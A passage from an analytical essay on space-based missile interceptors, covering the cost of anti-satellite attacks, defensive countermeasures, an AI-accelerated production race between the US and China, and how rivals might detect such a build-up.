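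Opening a gap would still be very hard. Publicly known tests have destroyed one satellite at a time, and Burdette notes that the US military aimed for only 6 to 10 interceptions in a week during the Cold War. China would have to destroy 110 satellites within minutes, and outsiders don't know how many suitable weapons it has.

It would be easier to open a gap in a smaller constellation meant only to stop missiles that survived a first strike. With 5,000 satellites, about 20 interceptors would be within range of Hami, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles there. But the first strike would probably hit China's anti-satellite weapons too. Burdette thinks the launchers are mobile, which would help some survive, but the large radars that reportedly guided China's 2007 test would be easier to find.

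### The Livermore cost ratio

The best-known estimate of what such an attack would cost comes from Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory that invented Brilliant Pebbles. Speed (1990), in *ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles*, compared the interceptors with small, non-nuclear rockets fired from the ground. For an attack that opens a gap, the ratio of American to Soviet costs is

cost ratio = S ÷ (β × A)

where S is the price of a satellite in orbit, A is the price of an anti-satellite weapon, and β is the share of the constellation within reach of the missiles. Speed used $2 million for the satellite, $500,000 for the weapon and 10 percent for the share within reach. The result is 40 to 1 in the attacker's favor. In a war of attrition every satellite counts, wherever it is, so β drops out and the ratio falls to 4 to 1.

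The 10 percent includes interceptors that would arrive only after the missile's motors had stopped, when it might already have released some of its warheads. If the defender has to hit missiles during the boost phase, Speed puts the share at 1 or 2 percent, and the ratio rises to between 200 and 400 to 1. All these figures assume that the satellites have no defenses and that every weapon hits.

The weapon's price is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody had built the cheap rocket that Speed imagined. Stein and colleagues think the weapons China and Russia have tested are probably much more expensive. Burdette estimates that China's cost $5 million to $11 million each, based on the price of similar missiles. The next table applies the same formula to Hami, with an $11 million weapon, the satellite prices used earlier, and launch at $500 per kilogram.

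| Price of one satellite | Opening a gap at Hami | War of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million (CBO) | 500 to 1 for the attacker | 2 to 1 for the attacker |
| $1.3 million (Stein and colleagues' best case) | 37 to 1 for the attacker | 7 to 1 for the defender |
| $100,000 (Pimpale's example) | 10 to 1 for the attacker | 24 to 1 for the defender |

Cheap satellites would let the defender win a war of attrition against today's weapons, but the attacker could still open a gap in the constellation for much less than it cost. The defender's advantage in attrition also depends on the weapons staying expensive. At Speed's price of roughly $1.25 million per weapon in today's money, the attacker would have a slight advantage even against the $1.3 million satellite.

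### How the defender might protect the satellites

Gregory Canavan, who had argued for Brilliant Pebbles alongside Edward Teller, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He wrote in *Notes on Space, Satellites, and Survivability* (1991) that a moderate mix of armor, maneuver and decoys would make an attacker spend 2 to 10 times as much as the defender. He expected single-interceptor satellites like Brilliant Pebbles to do 3 to 10 times better still.

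Part of the disagreement is about which costs to count. Speed includes the cost of the defender's satellites. Canavan argues that satellites that survive should not count as a cost, because the defender still has them, so he counts only the cost of protecting them. He agrees that the satellites should be counted if the protection fails. The dispute therefore depends on how well each form of protection works.

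A satellite that detects an approaching weapon can maneuver to avoid it. Canavan compares this to how American pilots over Southeast Asia, when they had warning, escaped anti-aircraft missiles by turning sharply and using flares and jammers. But Speed replies that ground radars could see the satellite move and redirect the weapon. The satellite is also likely to be several times heavier than the weapon, so it needs more fuel for the same change of course. US Space Command nevertheless includes "sustained space maneuver" among its top five needs, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint force needs kinetic and non-kinetic weapons for space war*.

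**Decoys.** A satellite could hide among cheap imitations. Decoys released in peacetime would eventually become distinguishable from the real satellite, because air drag slows light objects more than heavy ones, so it would be better to release them when an attack begins. With 30 convincing decoys, a single weapon would have about a 3 percent chance of picking the real satellite. But Speed calculates that the defender would need about 45 decoys per satellite just to match the attacker's spending, or 450,000 for a constellation of 10,000. For half the satellites within reach to survive, each would need about 110. The attacker could also stage false attacks to make the satellites use up their decoys. If the constellation works only in the boost phase, decoys might never be worth their cost.

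**Shooting back.** Advocates of the Strategic Defense Initiative thought it would be easy to shoot down the anti-satellite weapons of the time. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System* described the Soviet ones as so slow that an American interceptor could attack them as it would ICBM boosters. But an interceptor that destroys an anti-satellite weapon cannot then stop a missile, so the attacker still opens a gap in the defense. Separate defensive rockets would avoid this problem but add cost. Speed estimates that if those rockets and the attacking weapons each worked 90 percent of the time, a satellite would have a 39 percent chance of surviving ten attacks and a 6 percent chance of surviving thirty.

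The United States has become much faster at replacing satellites. Burdette reports that the record time from order to launch fell from 21 days in 2021 to 27 hours in 2023, and that SpaceX has put 143 satellites into orbit on one rocket. This speed helps in a war of attrition, but it can't close a gap in the constellation in time if the rival needs that gap for only a few minutes.

Spare interceptors are the simplest protection against a gap. If the defender doubled the Hami constellation to 54,000, China would have to destroy about 110 more satellites at the moment of launch. Destroying them would cost China $1.2 billion at $11 million per weapon, assuming every weapon hit, while the extra satellites would cost the defender about $600 billion at the CBO's price.

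### Lasers, jamming and weapons already in orbit

Lasers can temporarily blind a satellite's sensors or permanently damage them. Russia said in 2019 that it had deployed a mobile laser called Peresvet with at least five of its mobile missile divisions. China has fixed laser sites and has probably developed a mobile laser too, according to Stein and colleagues, who think both countries could use these lasers against interceptor satellites.

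Canavan took the threat from lasers seriously, but even he didn't expect them to open a gap in the constellation quickly, because a laser has to attack satellites one after another. He considered them a formidable weapon of attrition in the long run. A ground laser can fire again for little more than the cost of power, whereas the defender has to launch every kilogram of extra shielding.

Jamming and cyberattacks might do more in the few minutes available for interception, because interceptors usually need a warning and an order before they can fire. If interference delayed firing at Hami from 30 seconds after launch to 75, the 27,000 satellites would cover only about half the missiles there, even with every satellite in working order. Brilliant Pebbles reduced this risk by giving each interceptor its own sensors and computer, but a satellite that can fire without an order is also harder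 to restrain.

Weapons in orbit are a slower threat. A space mine is a satellite that stays close to its target and explodes on command. Canavan thought mines were the most serious orbital threat because they could be simple and light, while interceptors or lasers in orbit would need too much fuel to attack other satellites. But each mine threatens only one satellite, so threatening a whole constellation would take thousands. The mines would also be in orbit for months before they were used, giving the defender time to notice them and move away or attack them.

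### Deliberate debris

Destroying a satellite leaves fragments that can destroy others. How long they remain dangerous depends mainly on their altitude. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites at about 860 kilometers and created more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track. Most were still in orbit 15 years later. In November 2021 Russia destroyed an old satellite at about 480 kilometers, creating more than 1,500 trackable fragments. Most fell back to Earth within about two years.

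Between 300 and 600 kilometers, the thin air still slows the fragments, which sink into denser air and burn up. This takes months near the bottom of the range and several years near the top. It happens faster when the Sun is active, because the upper atmosphere heats up and expands. Some fragments are thrown into higher orbits and last longer.

Debris is a poor weapon against a particular part of the constellation, even though a state might expect it to clear fairly soon because interceptor satellites fly near 300 kilometers. The fragments soon spread along the original orbit and, over the following months, around the whole Earth. Nobody can steer them toward the 110 satellites over a silo field or keep them away from everyone else's satellites. They are very unlikely to hit any given satellite in the minutes before a missile launch, and would mainly raise the defender's losses over months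 or years.

The risk of debris from an attack therefore depends mostly on whether the attacker holds back, and a state with many satellites has more reason to do so. Trevithick quotes an American general who counted about 1,900 Chinese satellites in February 2026, up from fewer than 100 in 2013. Burdette finds that China has become more worried about hitting its own satellites and seems to prefer attacks that it can limit and control. North Korea has almost no satellites to lose, and in February 2026 it announced plans for "special assets" to attack its adversaries' satellites, according to Stein and colleagues. Russia is somewhere in between. Its 2021 test endangered its own cosmonauts on the International Space Station.

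The United States promised in 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and almost 40 other countries have since done the same. The Trump administration still supported the pledge in July 2026, Breaking Defense reported. Russia and China voted against a 2022 UN resolution that endorsed the idea. The pledge does not cover wartime use, but a state that never tests its weapons has less reason to trust them in a large attack.

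Interceptors in orbit would make such a rule harder to extend. A constellation that can hit a missile in space could probably hit some satellites too, so a rival might see no reason to give up its own weapons while the interceptors stayed.

### A nuclear detonation in space

A nuclear explosion is the only way to damage many satellites at once. The United States demonstrated this by accident in July 1962, when it detonated a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometers above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion filled part of the Earth's magnetic field with fast electrons. At least six satellites failed over the following months as they flew through this radiation. One was Telstar 1, a communications satellite that the United States launched the day after the test.

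Satellites in direct view of the explosion receive a burst of radiation at once, which might open a gap in the constellation if enough interceptors were nearby. The trapped electrons then wear out the electronics of other satellites over weeks or months. Shielding helps against both, and the designers of Brilliant Pebbles planned to include it. Without shielding, a single explosion could eventually disable much of the constellation, along with many satellites belonging to other countries.

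US officials have said since 2024 that Russia is developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon that it would station in orbit. They have not said that Russia has put a warhead there. President Putin has denied any such plan, but in April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that called on countries not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty already bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but not nuclear anti-satellite missiles kept on the ground.

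Burdette, writing about a war over Taiwan, sees little evidence that China is seriously considering a nuclear detonation in space, mainly because it would mean starting a nuclear war. But a state that had already suffered a nuclear first strike would have much less reason to hold back, especially if the explosion could help its remaining missiles get through. Interceptors meant to complete a first strike would therefore have to work in the conditions in which such a detonation is most likely.

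### American plans and disclosures in 2026

The United States is looking for ways to defeat other countries' large constellations. In August 2026 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, listed his priorities for fiscal years 2029 to 2033. The top two were "integrated space fires", meaning attacks on an enemy's space systems, and ways to counter large constellations in low orbit. He wanted both destructive weapons and non-destructive ones, such as jammers, but gave no details about them.

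Among the threats to America's own constellations, Zellmann worried most about cyberattacks and directed energy, such as lasers, because a cyberattack could affect many satellites at once and a laser shot costs little. If Whiting gets his weapons on time, they will arrive before Golden Dome's planned completion in 2035. China and Russia have at least as much reason to develop similar weapons.

A month later Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, said in a speech that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" that could defend American forces against hostile action. Smith's *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (2026) reports that when the host asked for details, Meink said he had chosen the phrase carefully and would only repeat it. A Space Force spokesperson added that commanders could use the weapons for both attack and defense, according to ABC News' *Air Force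 secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space* (2026).

Meink did not say what the weapons were, how many there were, when they reached orbit or whether they could destroy anything. Victoria Samson, who follows such weapons at the Secure World Foundation, suggested that he might mean jammers. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. faces global criticism after deploying weapons in space* (2026), also thought jammers likely. The statement is therefore not evidence that the United States has missile interceptors in orbit, though it was the first time an American official had publicly acknowledged any weapon there.

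China responded by urging the United States to stop its military build-up in space, as The Straits Times' *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (2026) reported. Samson expects China and Russia to use the disclosure to justify their own weapons. She thinks the United States would lose the most from a war in space because it depends on satellites more than anyone else.

### When the constellation is easiest to attack

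A war of attrition is easiest for the attacker at the start of the build-up. On the earlier schedule without AI, output rises from zero to 2,000 satellites a year over five years, so the defender has about 200 in orbit after one year and 800 after two. Burdette estimates that, at an illustrative ten interceptions a day, destroying all of SpaceX's satellites would take almost two years. At the same rate, a rival could destroy the first 200 interceptors in three weeks. It could then destroy 3,650 a year, more than the factory could make even at full output, so the constellation would never be completed.

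Using ten weapons a day would cost the rival about $40 billion a year at $11 million each, and no country has come close to sustaining that rate. If the rival used ten a week, then after about 16 months the defender would be launching satellites faster than the rival could destroy them.

Faster production shortens this early period. A factory that grew to 6,000 satellites a year over five years would, after about three years, be building them faster than a rival could destroy them, even at ten interceptions a day. A factory that started at 2,000 a year and doubled its output every year would reach that point in less than 11 months. A defender could also store finished satellites and launch them all quickly. Launching 7,800 in six months would put about 43 a day into orbit, more than four times as many as the rival could destroy.

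New satellites are also vulnerable individually. A new batch flies close together before spreading out, and its satellites may not yet be ready to maneuver or defend themselves. Speed wrote that the most "logical" Soviet strategy would arguably be to shoot down each satellite as soon as it reached orbit. The Soviet Union would then have had to destroy only the newest satellites, which would have had no large constellation to help defend them.

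A completed constellation is much harder to wear down, but the rival could still open a gap in it by striking many satellites at once. Doing that during a nuclear war would require enough weapons, tracking radars and working communications, and a first strike against the rival would try to destroy all three. A rival that doubts they would survive has a reason to use its anti-satellite weapons before the shield is finished, though it may also have reasons to wait.

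## Comparing the two sides when both use AI

A constellation that grows quickly can still fall behind if the rival raises the number of satellites the defense needs. The model below tracks the number of satellites in orbit and the number needed to counter the 110 missiles at Hami, a Chinese silo field. It assumes that no one attacks the satellites, the defender gets one shot at each missile, every interceptor hits, and launches keep up with production.

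The defender makes 2,000 satellites in the first year and doubles its output every year, as an industrial explosion might allow. After t years it has

satellites in orbit = 2,000 × (2^t − 1)

Each satellite lasts five years, so from the sixth year on losses lower this total by up to 3 percent. For M missiles at Hami, the defender needs

satellites needed = 248 × M

The figure rises from 248 to 1,178 if the missiles burn for 100 seconds instead of 190. The table shows when the defender catches up, assuming the rival starts to respond on the day the build-up begins.

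| What China does at Hami | Years until the defender catches up | Satellites needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 | 27,000 |
| Adds 50 missiles a year | 5.7 | 97,000 |
| Replaces all 110 missiles with 100-second ones | 6.1 | 130,000 |
| Replaces them and adds 50 more of the new type a year | 8.3 | 620,000 |
| Adds 50 in the first year and doubles its output every two years | 7.9 | 460,000 |
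| Adds 50 in the first year and doubles its output every year | Never | – |

The first result is slightly longer than the 3.4 years given earlier because that figure was for a factory already making 2,000 a year at the start.

If the attacker adds 50 missiles a year, the defender needs 12,400 more satellites a year, but it makes 16,000 in its fourth year. Switching once to a different missile raises the number of satellites needed almost fivefold, but this also only delays the defender, because a factory that doubles its output every year makes up the difference in a little over two years. The exception is a missile that burns out in 60 seconds, which satellites at 300 kilometers cannot reach, however many there are.

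If China both changes the missile and keeps adding more, the defender still catches up in theory. But by then its factories would have to be making more than 500,000 satellites a year, about 50 times the number of Starlinks now in orbit, and rockets would have to launch them all. The assumption of yearly doubling would probably have failed long before that.

Growth on both sides changes the result. Two thousand satellites can counter only eight missiles. If both sides double their output every year, a rival that adds more than about eight missiles in the first year stays ahead for good, and China has recently loaded 35 to 50 a year into its silos. If China's output doubles only every two years, the defender pulls ahead after almost eight years, when Hami would hold more than 1,800 missiles. China does not have the plutonium to arm that many, but unarmed missiles with real motors would use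 up just as many interceptors.

The defender's growth rate matters as much. If its output doubles every two years instead of every year, it needs 5.6 years against a rival that does nothing and almost 11 against one that adds 50 missiles a year.

### What a late response costs the rival

The rival may not notice the build-up at once, or may take time to decide on a response. The next table assumes that China adds no missiles until its response begins.

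| Delay before China responds | Defender catches up if China then adds 50 a year | Defender catches up if China's additions start at 50 a year and double yearly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 years | Never |
| 1 year | 5.4 years | Never |
| 2 years | 5.1 years | Never |
| 3 years | 4.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 4 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

A rival that can only add missiles at a steady rate loses little by starting a year late, because it would lose the race anyway. A rival that can grow as fast as the defender can start two years late and stay ahead, but if it starts more than about two years and eight months late, the defender can catch up.

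The value of new missiles also depends on timing. The earlier estimate for fielding a 100-second booster was 5 to 10 years. In the model, the defender has enough satellites to cover 110 such missiles after 6.1 years, so the booster would arrive too late to help in most of that range. But if AI sped up the rival's program by a factor of 2.5, as it did the interceptor program in the earlier illustration, the booster would arrive in two to four years and keep Hami uncovered until about year six. AI could therefore help the rival most by speeding up a missile that would otherwise come too late.

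### Whether AI reverses the cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale's argument that AI will turn the cost-exchange ratio in the defender's favor depends on AI making satellites far cheaper while the rival's missiles cost as much as before. In his longer essay, he estimates that putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost about $20 billion. Half of that pays for the interceptors, at $100,000 each. The other half pays for launch, assuming that each interceptor weighs about a ton and that Starship lowers the launch price to $100 per kilogram.

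At those prices, the 250 satellites that offset one missile at Hami would cost $50 million. That is a sixth of the $300 million upper figure used earlier for a missile and its silo, so the cost ratio would favor the defender. It would favor the attacker by 2.5 to 1 if the missile cost $20 million, and by 50 to 1 if it cost $1 million, as in Pimpale's example. A tenfold cut in the price of the CBO's $22 million satellite would not be enough. Even with launch at $500 per kilogram, 250 of those satellites would cost about $640 million, more than twice the upper figure for a missile and its silo.

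The premise that the rival's costs would stay the same is weaker. If AI also made the $300 million missile ten times cheaper, the attacker would regain the advantage even at Pimpale's satellite prices. He expects Russia to depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and thinks these will be several years behind the best. But Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months. Downloading a model does not give Russia the chips to run it widely or the factories to use its designs, so its costs might fall less than America's, but they would probably still fall.

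A first strike helps Pimpale's case more than cheap satellites do. If it destroyed 95 percent of the missiles at Hami before launch, only one in 20 of the missiles China added would survive on average. For each added missile, the defender would then need about 12 more satellites instead of 250, at a cost of $2.5 million, plus the warheads to attack the new silo. In the race model, a first strike that destroyed more than about 84 percent of the missiles would let the defender catch up even if both sides doubled their output every year. Pimpale has this case in mind. He considers a defense against an intact arsenal implausible and plans for a few dozen missiles at most.

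The rival would then have little reason to buy more silos, unless it could launch from them before the attacking warheads arrived. It would do better to buy submarines and mobile launchers that a first strike might miss. By Pimpale's rough figures, stopping each missile in a salvo takes 10,000 satellites, so his 100,000 could stop ten. He writes that a single submarine may carry 10 to 20 missiles.

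Pimpale answers that the side with better AI can respond to each countermeasure faster than the rival can devise the next. His detailed example of mobile launchers only partly supports this. The leader finds the launchers with radar satellites. The rival covers remote roads with tunnels of metal mesh and fabric, which takes weeks to months. The leader then needs satellites that can detect engine exhaust leaking through the tunnel walls, and the rival can respond by sealing the tunnels or switching to electric launchers. Pimpale points out that these measures would cost the rival a great deal. But even if AI designed the new satellites overnight, the leader would still have to build and launch them.

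### Construction time and the rival's own AI

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists construction time as one of three problems with missile defense, along with cost and nuclear weapons that do not arrive by missile. It considers the Trump administration's three-year promise for Golden Dome optimistic and argues that even three years would give a rival enough time to build more warheads or sabotage the project. The model supports this for China. The defender needs 3.9 years to cover today's missiles at Hami, and in that time China could add about 190 more at 50 a year, almost tripling the field.

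The essay's point about China's own AI industry requires only that China apply AI to its factories and weapons well enough to leave an American leader unsure that a first strike would work, even if China does not match the United States. That uncertainty gives China time to make its forces harder to destroy, which in turn gives it more time. The argument holds as long as each round of improvements arrives before the last one stops working. A sudden, large American lead could break this sequence, though the delay table suggests that the lead would have to translate into years of extra production.

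Russia's slow pace of adding missiles supports the author's view that it would fare worse than China. If China added missiles at Hami only as fast as Russia has added its Yars missiles, about 11 a year, it would delay the defender by just six months. But the author mostly expects Russia to lose influence because automated American and Chinese economies would outgrow it, much as the Soviet Union was outspent and then collapsed. That could happen without any interceptors in orbit, so it is weak evidence for a disarming defense. The author also acknowledges that China might supply Russia with models and computing power. And Russia's nuclear cruise missiles, which already fly too low for the satellites to stop, don't depend on Russian AI.

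The author argues that the smaller nuclear powers are in the weakest position because they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries. North Korea, for example, relies on China for food and coal. The smaller powers' arsenals are also small enough for a constellation to defend against. After 2.3 years, the defender in the model would have 7,800 satellites, the CBO's figure for defending against ten missiles. After 4.2 years, it would have 36,000, the American Physical Society's figure for ten solid-fuel missiles when the defender has time to decide whether to fire.

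In November 2025, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment about the possibility of a much faster AI take-off. They compared how fast progress in AI turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, a rival could be vulnerable for a time. They cited the Soviet Union as a precedent. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, it was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them, and the US Navy became better at tracking them than most people realize.

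Winter-Levy still expects limits in a fast take-off. AI cannot change the laws of physics, and a government has to test new weapons, rewrite its plans and rehearse an attack with thousands of steps. These reasons are sound, but slow institutions delay the rival as well as the leader. China, for example, took nearly a decade to go from deciding on its new force to loading the first hundred silos. His better argument is that many countermeasures are simple. A rival can put netting over roads or build dummy launchers without advanced AI, while the leader needs sensors, satellites and weapons that all work together.

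A fast take-off would probably help the leader soonest with work that needs no construction, such as searching the satellite images it already has for mobile launchers. Interceptors would still have to be manufactured, even if a very capable AI designed them.

### Coordinating interceptors, spotting decoys and finding gaps

Supporters of Golden Dome count AI among the reasons to build it. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that cheaper launch and advances in manufacturing, sensors, computing and AI have made a layered defense "achievable today". AI could improve such a defense, but the rival can use AI too.

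AI would most clearly help the defender by coordinating its interceptors. Suppose 110 interceptors are within reach of 110 missiles and each picks a target at random. Several interceptors would pick the same missile in some cases, leaving about 40 missiles untargeted. Software could prevent this by assigning each interceptor a different missile. But the estimates of constellation size already assume perfect coordination, so better software would only bring a real constellation closer to those estimates. The defender would still need at least one satellite within reach for each missile.

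Telling warheads from decoys is harder. Winter-Levy thinks machine learning could help by combining data from many sensors, but it would need reliable examples of the rival's decoys. The rival has good reason to hide them, and can change how its missiles behave in tests so that observers train their AI on misleading data. And if a warhead inside a balloon looks the same as an empty balloon to every sensor, more training cannot help an algorithm tell them apart.

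The defender would then have to collect new information. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would boil off a thin layer of its surface. The recoil would push a light decoy slightly off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. Engineers studied this idea during the Strategic Defense Initiative, and lasers have improved greatly since then. AI might speed up laser design. The rival could respond with heavier decoys, but each missile could then carry fewer of them. Better AI and better hardware together might favor the defender in this contest, but it takes place in midcourse, so the defender would need a large stock of other interceptors.

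The rival could use AI to design decoys and test them against copies of the defender's likely methods. Lalwani cites work by Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, who argues that AI could plan military deception well enough to offset improvements in surveillance. The rival also chooses which decoys to use and when to reveal them, so the defender may not see the best ones until a war.

A rival could find gaps in the constellation with an ordinary computer and little or no AI, because satellites follow predictable orbits. If 27,000 satellites were scattered at random over their latitude band, an average of 110 would be within reach of Hami, but the number would fall to about 80 at its lowest point on a typical day. A rival that waited for that moment could get about 30 missiles through. A defender that spaced its satellites evenly would have smaller gaps, and AI could help keep them small as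 satellites failed.

AI would therefore help the defender most with production, where it could greatly increase the number of satellites. It would help both sides in the contest over decoys and gaps in the defense, and the rival could often manage with less AI.

### The American lead over China

The United States leads China in AI models, but estimates of the lead differ. According to Epoch AI, American companies have made every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. But Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", because the top American model led by only 2.7 percent in March.

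These findings conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI and CAISI measure the gap in time, and a difference of a few percent in test scores can still represent months of progress. The choice of test matters too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) looked at Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best models at cyber tasks. None of these results shows how well a model can design a rocket motor or run a factory.

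The United States has an advantage in computing power that model scores don't measure. A country with more computing power can run more copies of the same AI and so automate more engineering at once. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even if it had the same models. American export controls are one cause of the shortage. DW (2026) reported that Chinese companies had responded by concentrating on open models built with "good enough" technology.

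The American lead in computing may not last. Pimpale expects both countries to be able to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers by 2030. Until then, the United States depends heavily on factories in Taiwan, and he thinks a Chinese attack on the island could cut off most of its new chips for several years. Such an attack could end the lead while the United States was trying to use it.

In manufacturing, the advantage depends on the product. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how China's open AI strategy reinforces its industrial dominance. China also builds factories much faster than most Western countries and makes nearly all of the world's humanoid robots. But the United States put 85 percent of the world's payload mass into orbit in 2025 and has the most productive satellite factory. Each country is therefore strong in what it would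 need to build, which is satellites and rockets for the United States and silos and missiles for China.

A lead in AI may not become a lead in production. Better AI can improve a factory's designs, but the factory still needs machine tools, electricity and suppliers, and China could use slightly older AI in a much larger industry. Even if the seven-month AI lead carried over completely, American automated production would start only seven months before China's, whereas a defender in the model needed a head start of about two years and eight months over a rival that could grow equally fast.

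Delaney explains that a small lead might also grow rapidly once AI can do AI research, and that the difference in abilities matters more than who reaches a given level first. A seven-month lead would mean much more if AI made a decade of engineering progress in that time. CAISI's April estimate of an eight-month lead was close to the average since 2023, so it doesn't suggest that the lead had begun to widen, though it covers only released models.

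China might also take the lead, and Pimpale thinks slower progress in AI would make that more likely because China has the stronger industry. But it would have to catch up in launch capacity before it could build a disarming defense. All countries other than the United States put about 480 tons into orbit in 2025. At that rate, launching even the CBO's 5,600-ton constellation would take more than 11 years, and satellites that last five years would fall out of orbit faster than China could replace them.

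## Judging whether the build-up would be noticed in time

In the race model, a rival whose output can grow as fast as the defender's can start about two years and eight months late and still stay ahead. By then the defender would have nearly 11,000 satellites in orbit, about as many as Starlink has now. China and Russia could not overlook that many objects, but they might mistake them for something else, so their warning time depends on when they can tell that the satellites are interceptors.

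### Signs at each stage

The table uses the three earlier schedules for the CBO's 7,800 satellites to show how many years before full coverage each sign would appear.

| What a rival could observe | Without AI | AI does the office work | Robots do the physical work too |
|---|---|---|---|
| First budgets and design contracts | 11.2 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| First flight tests | 9.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| Start of factory production | 7.2 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
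| 1,000th satellite in orbit | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

On the fastest schedule, a rival could not field a 100-second booster in time even if it started work when the first budget appeared, because the booster takes 5 to 10 years to field. But a rival that reacted when the factory opened could still add about 165 missiles at 50 a year.

Budgets give the earliest warning, at least in the United States, which published its plans for Golden Dome years ahead. The CBO's constellation would be hard to hide at about $37 billion a year. But at Pimpale's figure of $100,000 per satellite, buying and launching all 7,800 would cost about $3.5 billion in total, which could fit in a classified budget. With automation, fewer engineers and officials would also know about the project and might leak it.

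Contracts are a weaker sign because many military systems need the same equipment. *SpaceX Gets Nearly $4.2 Billion Nod From Space Force For Initial SB-AMTI* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that SpaceX won the work on aircraft-tracking satellites two days after a $2.3 billion contract for a military data network in orbit. Interceptors would need such a network, but so would ships and aircraft. The government can also withhold contractors' names. *Officials hedge SpaceX aircraft-tracking satellite bet with three smaller company contracts* (Novelly, 2026) reports that three more companies won aircraft-tracking contracts in August, and that the name of one remained secret.

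Factories that fill rocket motors need widely spaced buildings in case one explodes, and satellite images show that layout. Outside researchers revealed China's silo field at Yumen 15 months after work began, and the one at Hami after about 4 months. A converted motor plant would be harder to spot, and images of its roof would not show how many interceptors it makes.

**Flight tests** need a target missile, and countries with early-warning satellites can see its exhaust.

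**Launches** are impossible to hide but can come late in the build-up. If the defender stored its satellites and launched all 7,800 within six months, the launches would give rivals less than six months' warning instead of years.

Observers can narrow down a satellite's purpose from its orbit. Few commercial operators want to fly as low as 300 kilometers, but interceptors work best there.

A satellite's behavior in orbit, such as a sudden maneuver or the release of an object, is the most direct evidence that it is a weapon. But this evidence may come last, because a finished interceptor can sit idle for years.

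### One bus for several payloads

The same satellite bus could carry an internet antenna, a camera or an interceptor. Alongside Starlink, SpaceX operates Starshield, a network for governments built on a closely related bus (Jones, 2026, *What is Starshield?*). On its *Starshield* page, SpaceX offers sensing, communications and buses for customers' own payloads.

Outsiders can follow Starshield launches without learning what the rockets carried. The reference page *SpaceX Starshield* lists two launches in 2022 that each carried four classified satellites for an unnamed American agency. Observers generally assume these were early Starshield satellites but are still not certain.

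Other companies sell standard satellite buses. Apex, an American manufacturer, announced in 2025 that it would put interceptors on one of its commercial models for a demonstration in orbit.

Even with a shared bus, an interceptor would not be easy to hide on an internet satellite. By Wright's figures, the kill vehicle and booster together weigh about 510 kilograms. If SpaceX added them to working Starlinks, a full Falcon 9 could carry about 15 satellites instead of about 27, and anyone who counts satellites after each launch would see the drop. SpaceX could save the weight by removing the internet equipment, but those satellites would carry no customer traffic. A military model such as Starshield would be a better hiding place, because outsiders already expect secrecy around it.

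### A million computing satellites

SpaceX also plans to put data centers in orbit. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, approved up to a million of them on November 25, 2026. SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033, half by 2038 and all of them by 2040, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026).

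Parts of the plan would make it hard for a rival to check what the satellites are. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) notes that SpaceX intends to use different versions of the hardware at different heights, so inspecting one satellite would reveal little about the others. SpaceX also asked for a waiver from rules on describing its orbital planes. The satellites would communicate mostly by laser links, which outsiders can seldom intercept.

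However, their orbits would limit their use as interceptors. The application proposed two kinds of orbit. Satellites in the first would go no farther north than 30 degrees latitude and would never come within 640 kilometers of Hami. The second is sun-synchronous, meaning a satellite passes nearly over the poles and crosses each place at about the same local time every day.

The approved satellites would fly at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometers (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). From 500 kilometers, an interceptor would have to descend 300 kilometers to meet a missile at burnout, which cuts its sideways reach from 640 kilometers to about 565. Covering Hami from sun-synchronous orbits at that height would take about 51,000 interceptors, or 5 percent of the million satellites. Above about 840 kilometers, a 4 km/s interceptor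 could not reach Hami's missiles. Missiles that burn for only 100 seconds would be out of reach even from 500 kilometers.

The estimate of 51,000 also assumes that the satellites pass over Hami at all hours. A solar-powered computing satellite works best in an orbit that follows the line between day and night, and would pass over Hami only around dawn and dusk. If SpaceX put many of its low satellites into orbits with long periods of darkness, a rival would have good reason to ask why.

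Szondy gives the satellites' size as 70 to 75 meters, which is large enough to photograph easily but also large enough to hide an interceptor a few meters long. A rival could therefore be right to worry about the plan even if SpaceX builds only computers. Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) already describes orbital data centers as part of Golden Dome and traces them back to Brilliant Pebbles.

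### China's Shiyan-33

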